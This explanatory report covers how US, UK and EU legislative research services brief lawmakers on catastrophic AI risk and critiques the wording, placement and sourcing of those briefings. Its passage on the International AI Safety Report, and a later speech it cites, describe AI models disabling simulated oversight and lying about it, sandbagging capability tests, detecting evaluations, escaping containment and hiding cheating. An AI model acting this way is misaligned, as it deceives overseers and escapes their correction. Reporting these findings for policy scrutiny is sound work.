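# How Legislative Research Services Brief Lawmakers on Catastrophic AI Risk

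## Which bodies brief legislators on AI, and which risk claims reached them?

A legislative research service is a nonpartisan office that supplies a legislature's members and committees with research. Legislators vote on more subjects than they can study, so the service's researchers read the technical and legal literature, consult specialists and write short papers for them. Some services also carry out technology assessments, which examine a technology's likely effects and the policy choices it raises. Since 2023, researchers at these services have had to deal with warnings from prominent scientists and company heads that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass deaths, escape human control or drive humans extinct. The services that have faced these warnings include the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in the United States, the Parliamentary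 Office of Science and Technology (POST) in the United Kingdom, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS).

### The four services

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, serves both chambers regardless of party. By law, its staff may assist only members, committees and congressional staff, according to its *About Site & FAQs*. It describes itself as "shared staff" to Congress in a recruitment notice, HNBA's *The Library of Congress, Congressional Research Service*. Ballotpedia's undated profile, *Congressional Research Service*, puts its staff at about 600. CRS produces reports on major policy issues, confidential memoranda, seminars and expert testimony. Anyone can read the reports, which have been searchable on Congress.gov since March 2025, as Weber (2025) announced in *Improved Public Access to CRS Reports on Congress.gov*. The memoranda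 stay private, so the public reports are only part of what CRS tells members about AI.

GAO is also part of the legislative branch, but it is an audit office. Its staff examine how federal agencies spend money and run programmes, and they recommend changes, which CRS analysts do not do. Most of the work starts with a request from a committee's leaders or a requirement in law. GAO publishes audit reports, testimony, technology assessments and two-page explainers on new technologies. It employs more than 3,000 people, several times as many as CRS, but only a small share work on science and technology. Congress funds both offices through the same bill. The index to the U.S. Senate's *Legislative Branch Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a hearing record, lists both GAO and the Library of Congress.

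POST serves both Houses of the UK Parliament with only 13 permanent staff, eight of them on research, according to *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026), an article in the *BioLaw Journal*. Those eight cover biology, health, energy, the environment and social science as well as computing. The office's best-known product is the POSTnote, a briefing of a few pages. POSTnotes draw on extensive consultation with experts and stakeholders, according to w4mp's *POST* (2025), a guide for people who work for MPs. A board meets quarterly to discuss proposals for POSTnotes and advise on topics. POST's *About our board* lists its members as MPs and peers in rough proportion to party strength, researchers nominated by the national academies, and representatives of parliamentary teams. MPs with questions of their own usually go to the House of Commons Library, a separate and larger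 office.

EPRS is the European Parliament's in-house research department, founded in 2013 and staffed by a few hundred people. It works for the Parliament's committees and for individual members, who can ask it for tailored answers. Its publications range from notes of a page or two to book-length studies, and most are free online. It also supports the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, a group of members who commission technology assessments, often from outside academics.

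Committee staff, think tanks and government departments also brief legislators, but on different terms. Committee staff in the US Congress work for the majority or the minority and help their side draft bills and win votes. Think tanks choose their own questions and may argue for an answer. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary, urges policymakers to spend most of their energy on AI harms it considers more urgent than human extinction, and discloses in a closing note that the AI developer Meta is a donor to Brookings. CRS analysts give no such advice and have no such donors. Government departments answer to ministers and defend policy. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, sent a scientific review of AI risks to the chair of the Commons science committee, and his covering letter (Kyle, 2025) opened with the government's plan to speed up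 growth through AI.

### Misuse, loss of control, extinction

The warnings that reached the four services fall into three groups. The group with the most evidence is misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, most often through biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of an expert review that governments set up after a 2023 summit, found that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. It is hard to assess how much the need for materials still holds attackers back. The evidence on cyber attacks is firmer. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and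 in one competition an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The usual explanation for how this might happen is misalignment, which is AI behaviour that conflicts with what the developers or users intended. It does not require malicious intent, although someone could also instruct a system to evade control.

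Extinction is a degree of harm, whereas misuse and loss of control are ways harm might come about. An engineered virus or an uncontrolled system might conceivably cause extinction, but either might also do great damage that falls well short of it. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems. Existential risk is the extreme case of catastrophic risk, in which humanity goes extinct or civilisation permanently collapses.

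Writers often use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers complained about this in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They proposed sorting crises by how well a state can respond. In their scheme, local authorities handle emergencies and regional authorities handle disasters. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response, is unmanageable or mismanaged at first, and causes large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event overwhelms every state.

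A briefing that puts AI tests related to biological weapons in the same "existential risk" section as human extinction could mislead legislators. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. Evidence that a chatbot can help a novice in the laboratory is relevant to the risk of such an epidemic and hardly at all to the risk of extinction. A member who thinks extinction far-fetched may skip the section and miss the biosecurity evidence, while another may conclude that laboratory tests have shown extinction to be likely. The Brookings commentary has a similar problem. Its summary places everything from loss of control to extinction under "existential", although a system that nobody could switch off might do no worse than wreck a power grid. The commentary's author also observes that policymakers tend to dismiss existential concerns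 as overblown and speculative, which is a practical reason not to put other risks under that label.

The CNAS distinction classifies past crises better than forecasts, because nobody knows before an event whether states will cope with it. Drexel and Withers were also writing for national security officials, and their conclusion that catastrophic risks are nearer and less speculative than existential ones suits those readers. Their June 2024 judgement that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, did not yet obviously change catastrophic risk in any field is out of date, because it came before the 2025 tests in which developers could not rule out help with weapons.

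The term "systemic risk" is also ambiguous in European texts. In the EU's AI Act, it refers to large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs, and warn readers of the difference in a footnote.

### From an open statement to a government-backed review

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that legislative research services could cite when reporting the claim that AI poses a risk of extinction. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,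 who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

The statement made the claim newsworthy and attached respected names to it. It gives no probability, date, evidence or account of how extinction would happen, so its credibility depends entirely on who signed it. Some signatories ran companies that were building the technology, which a sceptic can read as either a confession or advertising. The signatories had agreed that the risk deserved priority alongside nuclear war, but the press release's headline went further and put the risk itself "on scale with" nuclear war. A researcher in a neutral office can safely report that these people signed the statement, but can use it to support little beyond that.

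Governments took up the subject five months later, at a summit in Bletchley Park, England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It refers to "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. Its specific concerns are intentional misuse, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear, so two of the three groups of claims received diplomatic approval and the last did not. This was a large change for research services, which could now report that 28 governments had recognised a potential for catastrophic harm, a fact that members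 of any party can check. That recognition is not evidence that the harm is likely. The declaration is a negotiated text, and its signatories promised to build a scientific understanding of the risks because they did not yet have one.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of that promise. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement issued on the summit's last day, set the terms. The UK would commission Bengio to chair the review and provide the secretariat, and the participating countries would send representatives to an advisory panel. The writers would summarise existing research without producing new findings or making policy recommendations. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The full edition is the review Kyle sent to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee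 and sits on POST's board, with a promise to place copies in the libraries of both Houses.

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior academic advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers decided which comments to adopt, and no government had a veto. The senior advisers included Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about such warnings.

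The team began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions in October 2025 because the field was moving too fast for one annual report, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The second edition has a narrower scope than the first, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks that come with the most capable models.

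Bengio and colleagues write that for loss of control to happen, AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity.

The evidence on capability comes mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about doing so. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which weakens safety tests that depend on their not knowing. However, agents in 2025 failed on long tasks, lost track of their progress and could not reliably copy themselves to new machines, partly because they could not pass identity checks to rent computing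 power. The length of the tasks that agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The report describes two ways a system can develop unintended propensities. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at persuading evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct. Second, a model may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Opportunity depends on the setting, particularly how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do.

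Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. Experts disagreed about how likely it was. "Some experts" thought extinction plausible, while others argued that AI would never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time. Bengio and colleagues did not settle the disagreement and called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

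The evidence in that edition stops before December 2025. In September 2026 Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that agents from leading companies had in recent months escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and altered answers to hide cheating. The speech did not go through the same review as the report. Still, if a briefing to members in late 2026 includes the claim that "current systems" cannot cause loss of control, that claim describes the systems of 2025.

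A neutral office can cite such a review far more easily than an open letter because governments asked for it, the procedure is public, people on both sides of the argument worked on it, and it contains no recommendations that could embarrass an impartial service. It also covers research that nobody at an office like POST, whose eight researchers cannot evaluate frontier models themselves, would have time to read. But the government backing is weaker than it sounds. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or the governments that supported it. Critics can also fairly point out that Bengio signed the extinction statement before he became chair, although the writing team shared control over the content. The 2026 edition's list of nominating governments and bodies includes the UK, the EU and China but not the United States, so POST and EPRS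 can cite the review as partly their own side's work, while CRS and GAO cannot.

A newer review, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, appeared under the authority of the United Nations on 1 July 2026. It warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two reviews are not fully independent. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports his comment that science could not currently guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee is not evidence that catastrophe is probable, but a briefing that shortens the remark can easily lose that distinction.

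### Four questions for any briefing

Two services can cite the same review and leave their readers with opposite impressions. To compare them it helps to ask the same things of every document: where the researchers put the claim, whom they cite for it, how they word it, and what evidence they offer. An invented sentence shows what each question picks up:

"Some experts argue that advanced AI could one day escape human control, with potentially catastrophic consequences, although others consider this speculative."

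Nothing in the sentence is false, but a member who reads only the summary would miss it if it appeared on the eighth page of a ten-page briefing, under "Other considerations", after bias, privacy and jobs. If it were in the summary, it would tell the member that loss of control is one of the things the bill is about.

The citation is to "some experts", so the reader cannot tell whether that means two professors or hundreds, or whether they run AI companies. Surveys of AI researchers could supply a rough number. A footnote would also help, but the choice of source matters because the 2023 statement would give readers a list of signatures, while the International AI Safety Report would give them a chapter of findings.

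The wording combines attribution with hedging. By writing "some experts argue", the service reports a view without adopting it, while "could", "one day" and "potentially" signal uncertainty. Together, these hedges make the risk sound remote, whereas the review describes it as ambiguous. The closing clause sets "others" against "some" as if the camps were equal in size, but the sentence gives no information about their sizes. The choice of "catastrophic" also matters, because many readers would have taken the sentence to be about extinction if it had said "existential".

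The briefing gives no evidence. It could have added that models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests, or that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. Both findings come from the same chapter of one report, and a briefing that included only one of them would push its reader firmly in one direction. A service's evidence threshold is how much support a claim needs before the service will report it or state it in its own voice. Each of the four services has its own rules on this. Prominence is a separate question from evidence, since a briefing can put an unsourced claim in its summary and an excellently sourced one on its last page.

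## What did the Congressional Research Service tell Congress about catastrophic AI risk?

CRS analysts were writing about AI for Congress before the 2023 warnings, under rules that limit how they can handle claims that AI might cause a catastrophe.

### Independence and its limits

The U.S. Code directs the Librarian of Congress, who oversees CRS, to grant it "complete research independence". The same law requires CRS to advise and assist "without partisan bias" any committee that asks, and to choose staff for their fitness, regardless of their politics. These provisions protect analysts from the Librarian better than from members of Congress, who fund the service and decide what it works on. CRS reports end with a notice that the service operates "solely at the behest of and under the direction of Congress".

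CRS policy bars analysts from recommending legislation. Instead, an analyst writes that "Congress might consider" an option and gives arguments for and against it. Managers and reviewers check each draft for accuracy, balance and tone before publication. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement does not fit this format easily, because its one sentence combines a claim that AI poses a risk of extinction with a call to make that risk a global priority. An analyst can therefore report the statement only as a demand made by others.

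A 2012 dispute shows how this neutrality can come under pressure. That September, CRS published a study by its economist Thomas Hungerford comparing top tax rates since 1945 with economic growth. He found no clear sign that cutting the rates had produced growth, and some sign that it had concentrated income at the top. Republican senators objected to his methods and to wording such as "tax cuts for the rich". CRS withdrew the study within weeks, during a presidential campaign partly about taxes, and reissued it in December, after the election, with modest changes and the same conclusion. The dispute had no connection with AI, but an analyst who remembered it would know that a word like "extinction" can attract complaints as much as a finding can.

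CRS keeps the same number when it updates a report, so an old link leads to the newest version. If CRS doesn't update a report, the old text stays up. CRS may also have sent a senator worried about loss of control a confidential memorandum with several pages on the subject.

### The 2021 overview

Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy, wrote most of CRS's general reports on AI. Harris (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the technology and federal activity on it and identified four sets of issues for Congress: jobs, international competition and research spending, technical standards, and ethics and bias.

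Advanced AI comes up on the second page, in a passage on definitions. Harris explained that existing systems were "narrow AI", built for particular tasks, and that most analysts believed general AI, meaning systems that behave intelligently across a range of cognitive tasks, was "unlikely to occur for a decade or longer". This claim has no footnote, so members could not tell who the analysts were or how sure they felt. Researchers had already surveyed AI experts on this question and found wide disagreement, so Harris could have given a range of dates. The forecast also gave members little reason to ask how general AI might go wrong, since it suggested the technology was unlikely before 2031.

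The dangers of very capable AI appear eight pages later, under the label "AI hype and reality". Harris quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had written in *The New York Times* that some people worried about "superintelligent" AI. Mitchell thought the greater danger was that people would trust AI systems too much and give them too much autonomy without understanding their limits. The passage doesn't name the worried people or give their argument, so members read the reply without the claim it answered. Leaving the argument out was easier to defend in 2021 than it would be now. Superintelligence must have seemed a long way off from the deep learning systems described on the same page, which misread a face when a little noise was added to the picture.

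Harris did not leave a subject out just because it was uncertain. Harris spent several pages on how many jobs AI would destroy. One journalist had collected 19 studies whose estimates ranged from 1.8 million to 1 billion jobs lost and from 1 million to 890 million created, and had concluded that there were about as many predictions as experts. Harris reported the full range and explained that the estimates differed because the studies defined AI differently, covered different countries and periods, and tried to predict a fast-changing technology. Some of the same difficulties apply to catastrophic risk. Harris could have covered superintelligence in the same way, and much more briefly, by saying who expected it, who did not, and why they disagreed.

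In the report's summary, Harris wrote that some stakeholders already wanted AI development slowed until research and policy caught up. The reasons given were bias, opaque decisions, scarce expertise and inadequate law.

### June and August 2023

Ten days after the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, Harris wrote *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a two-page Congressional Research Service In Focus. It raises concerns about invented facts and disinformation, bias, cheating and transparency in education and research, job losses, and security failures that spread from one large model to the many products built on it. Harris gives mental health therapy and forensic sketches as examples of high-risk uses that Congress might restrict. The document does not contain the terms "existential", "extinction", "catastrophic", "loss of control" or "general intelligence".

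The background section of the In Focus mentions "capability overhang", which Harris defined as hidden capabilities that a model's developers and users did not anticipate and that emerge as models grow. The idea is relevant to loss of control, because developers who do not know what a model can do cannot be sure that their safeguards cover it. Harris did not make that connection and presented the term as a fact about the technology. In the discussion of testing and transparency, Harris asked whether Congress should require independent testing of the largest models, since companies keep them closed and test them internally. Anyone worried about dangerous capabilities would want the same policy, so a member might have supported it without hearing of that worry.

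The Congressional Research Service updated the In Focus in April 2025 as *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), changing "Questions for Congress" in the title to "Considerations for Congress".

Two months after the first version, Harris (2023) gave the new Congress a 12-page overview, *Artificial Intelligence*. None of the five terms appears in it either. The section on potential risks covers bias, unexplained decisions, false content, jobs and gaps in the law. For other issues, including jobs and standards, Harris referred readers to the 2021 report, which still contained the forecast of "a decade or longer". The 2023 overview has no forecast. It calls the new models "general-purpose AI", meaning that people can adapt them to many tasks. A newcomer could easily confuse this term with the "general AI" that the older report had described as far off.

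The overview covers the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made at the White House in July 2023. Harris also cites critics who thought technology firms asked for regulation to protect their own interests, and others who thought the firms put speed ahead of safety and accuracy. The overview does not mention that, seven weeks before the commitments, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory had signed the extinction statement, which compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

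The statement contained no evidence, which would have been a reasonable ground for leaving it out, but Harris did not hold every warning to that standard. The national security section includes a warning that AI systems "pose grave security challenges" for which the United States was unprepared, among them novel cyber weapons and "the design of advanced biological weapons". It comes from written testimony that Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, had given to a Senate committee that March. Like the statement, his warning was an expert's assertion, but he made it at a Senate hearing, an official event that an analyst can cite without appearing to take up a campaign.

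### The regulation report of June 2025

By June 2025 CRS had far more to draw on. Governments had met at Bletchley, the United States and Britain had set up institutes to test advanced models, and the first full International AI Safety Report had been out for more than four months. Harris's main report on AI law, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), runs to 27 pages and 170 footnotes. Its summary gives "bias and inaccuracies in AI-generated output" as its examples of problems that people hope to minimise. The summary also describes an apparent shift in federal focus from AI safety under President Biden to security under President Trump, but it does not explain what the safety concerns had been.

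Of the five search terms, only "existential" appears, and only once. It is on page 4 of the Congressional Research Service's official copy, in a quotation from a Stanford report by Florence G'sell. G'sell argued that governments could not wait for perfect information, because by then it might be too late to keep the technology from leading to "existential or unacceptable risk". Harris introduced the quotation as a summary of the Stanford report's view of the regulation debate, not as CRS's own view. The quotation is about when to regulate. It does not explain what an existential risk is, how AI might pose one or who disputes it, and neither did Harris. The passage therefore gives members no means of judging whether G'sell was right about the danger of delay.

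Harris addressed misalignment in one sentence on the previous page, writing that whatever approach Congress took, it was still technically difficult to make AI systems "align with human goals and values", and that researchers were still working on reliable solutions. CRS said this in its own voice and without hedging, a stronger endorsement than it ever gave the extinction claim. Harris cited an article on the World Economic Forum's website and did not say what might happen if the research failed.

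Near the end of the report, Harris relays a warning from "some experts" about a "race to the bottom", in which AI systems become unsafe because developers are hurrying. The only source in the footnote is an Axios newsletter about a warning from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Harris could have named him, and members might have weighed the warning differently had they known it came from the leader of a company competing to develop AI.

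The sources were uneven in quality. In a footnote, Harris labeled *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, "non-peer reviewed". The paper is about how governments should handle models with dangerous capabilities, but Harris used it only for an estimate of how much computing power existing models had needed. The label is fair, but the newsletter and the World Economic Forum article were not peer reviewed either, and Harris did not label them.

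Caution is a less likely explanation for other omissions. Harris reported that the United States took part in the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute at the same time, but not that the declaration agreed at the summit had made the potential for catastrophic harm part of the official American position. Harris also did not mention the International AI Safety Report, even in a footnote, but did cite a United Nations advisory body, several think tanks and a number of law firms.

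### Biological weapons and human control

The 2023 passage on biological weapons and the 2025 sentence on alignment are the closest these general reports come to the two leading routes to catastrophe. Both are written flatly, in the present tense. The biological passage quotes Matheny but names him only in a footnote, so to anyone who skips the notes, CRS seems to endorse the quotation. The alignment sentence has no attribution in the text. The biological passage names a harm that anyone can picture, but it does not explain how AI would help design a weapon or what obstacles an attacker would still face. The alignment sentence describes a technical problem in some detail but does not say what harm could result.

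A member would probably read the biological claim as a threat and the statement on loss of control as engineering work in progress. By June 2025, researchers had already published laboratory tests in which models switched off a simulated oversight mechanism. Harris could have reported those tests, along with their artificial conditions, to give members a statement on loss of control comparable to the biological claim.

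CRS also had a specialist, Todd Kuiken, cover AI in biology. He wrote a full report in 2023, *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences: Uses, Safety, Security, and Oversight*, and later an In Focus on AI and biosecurity. Both are in CRS's list of its work on AI, which has a separate category for biological sciences.

### What CRS published in 2026

That list, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dates from 20 November 2026 and has 75 entries in 12 categories, including 12 entries on defence and national security, 10 on infrastructure and five on the biological sciences. There is no category for safety, alignment or loss of control. The word "safety" appears in two titles, those of Kuiken's report and a short legal note on whether antitrust law affects collaboration on AI safety. Titles are a crude measure of coverage, because a report on another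 subject may discuss loss of control at length, and CRS left out products that only touch on AI. Still, the list shows what a congressional aide would find when looking for help, and it gives no clear starting point on loss of control.

The nearest thing to a starting point might be the Congressional Research Service (CRS) In Focus *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence: Executive Order 14409 Explained*. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and CRS published the In Focus on 9 July, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the order's tasks, the agencies responsible and the deadlines. The Treasury and the security agencies were to form a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity by 2 July. By 1 August, the National Security Agency and others were to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI and a voluntary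 framework for government access to certain frontier models before release.

CRS is most useful here because a member can take the list into a hearing and ask which deadlines the agencies missed. But the list follows the order's priorities. Legis1 describes the order as a turn from AI safety to AI security, with advanced AI as both a strategic asset and a possible means of attack. The benchmarks the order requires could in principle test whether a model resists control, but a member would have to know to ask about that.

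CRS also briefed Congress on frontier models because of a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted exceptions to how the government could use its models, and the president intervened in February 2026. CRS wrote an In Focus on the dispute and then revised it, and the analyst's judgement changed between the two versions. In the version of 5 May, the Congressional Research Service (2026) told members that some studies had described the "potential limitations" of frontier models, and gave two very different examples. The UK's AI Security Institute had found "vulnerabilities in every system [it] tested", which concerns safeguards that fail, and Stanford's AI Index had reported that complex reasoning remained a challenge, which concerns tasks that models cannot do.

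The later version, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*, refers instead to limitations "particularly regarding safety risks". After the British finding, it replaces the sentence about reasoning with an account of Anthropic's release of a model called Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners in April 2026, including the company's explanation for the restriction. CRS also corrected the date of the British study from December 2024 to December 2025. The first date could not have been right, because the institute took its present name only in February 2025. These small edits changed a remark about what AI could not do into one about what made it risky. They also backed the claim with a government testing body's findings, which are much better support than Harris had found for the 2025 sentence on alignment.

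CRS's account of this dispute is mainly about procurement, competition and the limits of executive power. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that a CRS report released on 31 July outlined several options for Congress on the government's authority to restrict AI providers and on the future of frontier AI development.

### Does a claim need a law behind it?

Much of this is consistent with a rule that CRS includes a claim once it is tied to a statute, an agency or a bill. In the August 2023 overview, the most alarming possibility, AI taking part in decisions to use nuclear weapons, appears only in a list of pending bills, because one of them would have prohibited it. Job losses got several pages in 2021, the year after Congress passed a law ordering a national study of AI's effect on the workforce. CRS's revisions followed the same pattern. By 3 April 2024, five months after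 President Biden's order on AI, the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024) had reached its eighth version. The version record of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris's August overview, shows version 1. An order sets deadlines that give analysts something to update as each one passes, unlike a general debate about risk.

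The most concrete description of catastrophic harm in the 2025 regulation report also comes from a bill. In a box on state laws, Harris described California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have made developers test their largest models and let the state sue over "critical harms", such as those from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill's own list also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, caused by a model acting with limited human oversight. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The box left out both of these provisions, which dealt with loss of control.

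The 2025 report treated President Biden's order similarly. Harris explained that the order had required companies to report on "dual-use" models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and defined a computing operation in a footnote. Harris did not include the order's definition of a dual-use model, though a footnote refers readers to the separate report on the order. That definition named three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The general report therefore gave the threshold without the reason for it, although a president had already included loss of control in an official document with legal force.

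CRS reports describe the duties, thresholds and deadlines that an official act sets, but they often leave out the fear that prompted it. This fits the service's job, since those provisions are what Congress can amend. It also makes the reports less useful for judging whether a threshold makes sense. A member who knows that developers had to report above a certain level of computing power, but not which dangers the order was meant to address, can judge the requirement only by its cost.

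State law is another difficulty for the rule. In June 2026 a leading AI developer proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among these laws. SB 53's legal definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. Two House members, one from each party, were circulating their own draft AI bill the same week as the proposal. If official status were enough, CRS should have had a product on these state laws by the autumn, but none of the 75 titles in the November list is about them. Analysts may have covered the subject in memoranda or in reports with broader titles, or a claim may need a federal sponsor before it gets its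 own report.

One of two other explanations for the pattern is that misuse has always had better evidence behind it than loss of control, and a careful service would give it more space for that reason alone. This explains some of the gap but not the details. The biological passage in 2023 rested on one witness's testimony, while the alignment sentence in 2025 came after two years of published experiments. If the service had allocated space by evidence, the alignment passage should have been fuller.

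The second is staffing, and it may matter more. CRS organises its work around analysts with established subjects. Kuiken wrote or co-wrote four of the five entries on biology in the November list, and Kelley Sayler, who covers military technology, wrote or co-wrote seven of the 12 on defence. Autonomous weapons raise a question of human control over machines, and CRS has published on them repeatedly. They are the subject of a Pentagon policy and an international negotiation, and a CRS analyst follows both. No analyst is clearly responsible for loss of control over general-purpose AI. Laws and agencies probably affect staffing too, because members ask about the programmes they oversee and CRS assigns analysts to answer them. If so, CRS will receive few requests about a danger that no committee oversees, and will therefore write few reports on it, however much the evidence for it improves.

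## What did the Government Accountability Office count as evidence of AI risk?

GAO holds its staff to a written standard of evidence, so its choices about AI risk are easier to trace than those of CRS. The standard comes from auditing, where staff look for records that prove what an agency or company did. No such records exist for AI systems that have not been built yet.

### After the Office of Technology Assessment

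In 1972, Congress created a separate office for questions about new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. OTA's analysts published about 750 studies, most of which set out choices for Congress without picking one. After winning both chambers in 1994, Republicans ended OTA's funding from fiscal year 1996 to show that they could cut Congress's own budget. The office closed in September 1995.

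OTA's analysts were willing to describe disasters that had not happened. In a 1993 study of weapons of mass destruction, they estimated that an aircraft releasing 100 kilograms of anthrax spores upwind of Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, depending on the weather. They estimated the consequences of such an attack but not its likelihood. GAO later criticised federal agencies for assessing AI in much the same way.

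GAO gradually took on part of OTA's work. It began its own technology assessments in 2002 and hired its first chief scientist in 2008, according to *Science and Technology* (2025), GAO's account of its services to Congress. In January 2019 it set up a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. That October the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises governments, reported gaps in the scientific support that GAO and CRS gave Congress, including in horizon scanning, the search for technologies that may become important years from now. The Academy considered a new agency but preferred to strengthen the existing offices and add an advisory one. GAO's team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025. By early 2025 it had published 32 technology assessments and 53 Science & Tech Spotlights, two-page explainers that take about three months to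 produce.

Some of GAO's advice is private, like CRS memoranda. In 2023 and 2024, its experts commented on 17 pieces of draft legislation, including AI bills, for eight committees and the staff of five members.

### From a senators' letter to a published report

GAO's series on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, began with a 2023 request from Senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters. They asked for a detailed assessment of the technology's potential harms and how to mitigate them, according to Markey's office in *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025). GAO also often starts technology assessments on its own initiative, so that one study can serve several committees.

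Staff next scope the request, turning a broad request into questions they can answer. GAO split this one into a series of reports. It explained the technology in June 2024, described how companies build and test it in October 2024, and covered the effects on people and the environment in April 2025, nearly two years after the senators asked about harm. The fourth report, in July 2025, covered federal agencies' use of generative AI.

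For the first two reports, GAO's staff interviewed representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, chosen from the companies that had made voluntary AI commitments to the White House in 2023. An official act therefore influenced whom GAO consulted, as official acts influenced what CRS wrote about. The staff also read the companies' white papers and searched databases for government reports, conference papers and scholarly articles published from 2022 to 2024. For the first report, they used the literature to define terms, compare kinds of AI and find possible uses in business, medicine, education and software, and they did not mention dangers when describing the search.

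Some GAO studies also use a panel of experts. For a 2026 report on AI and privacy, GAO convened a panel whose members warned, among other things, that AI could expose personal details in raw data, according to the HSToday news report *Gaps in Federal AI Privacy Guidance Prompt Call for OMB Action*. GAO then compared the Office of Management and Budget's guidance to agencies with ten selected challenges and made two recommendations. A panel lets GAO treat expert judgement as evidence, because the finding is that the experts identified a risk. GAO could do the same for loss of control over AI by convening researchers with different views on it and reporting where they disagree.

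GAO then sends its drafts out for comment. It sent the October 2024 draft to selected outside specialists and adopted the technical corrections it thought appropriate. In an audit, the agencies under review see the draft, and GAO prints their written replies at the back of the report.

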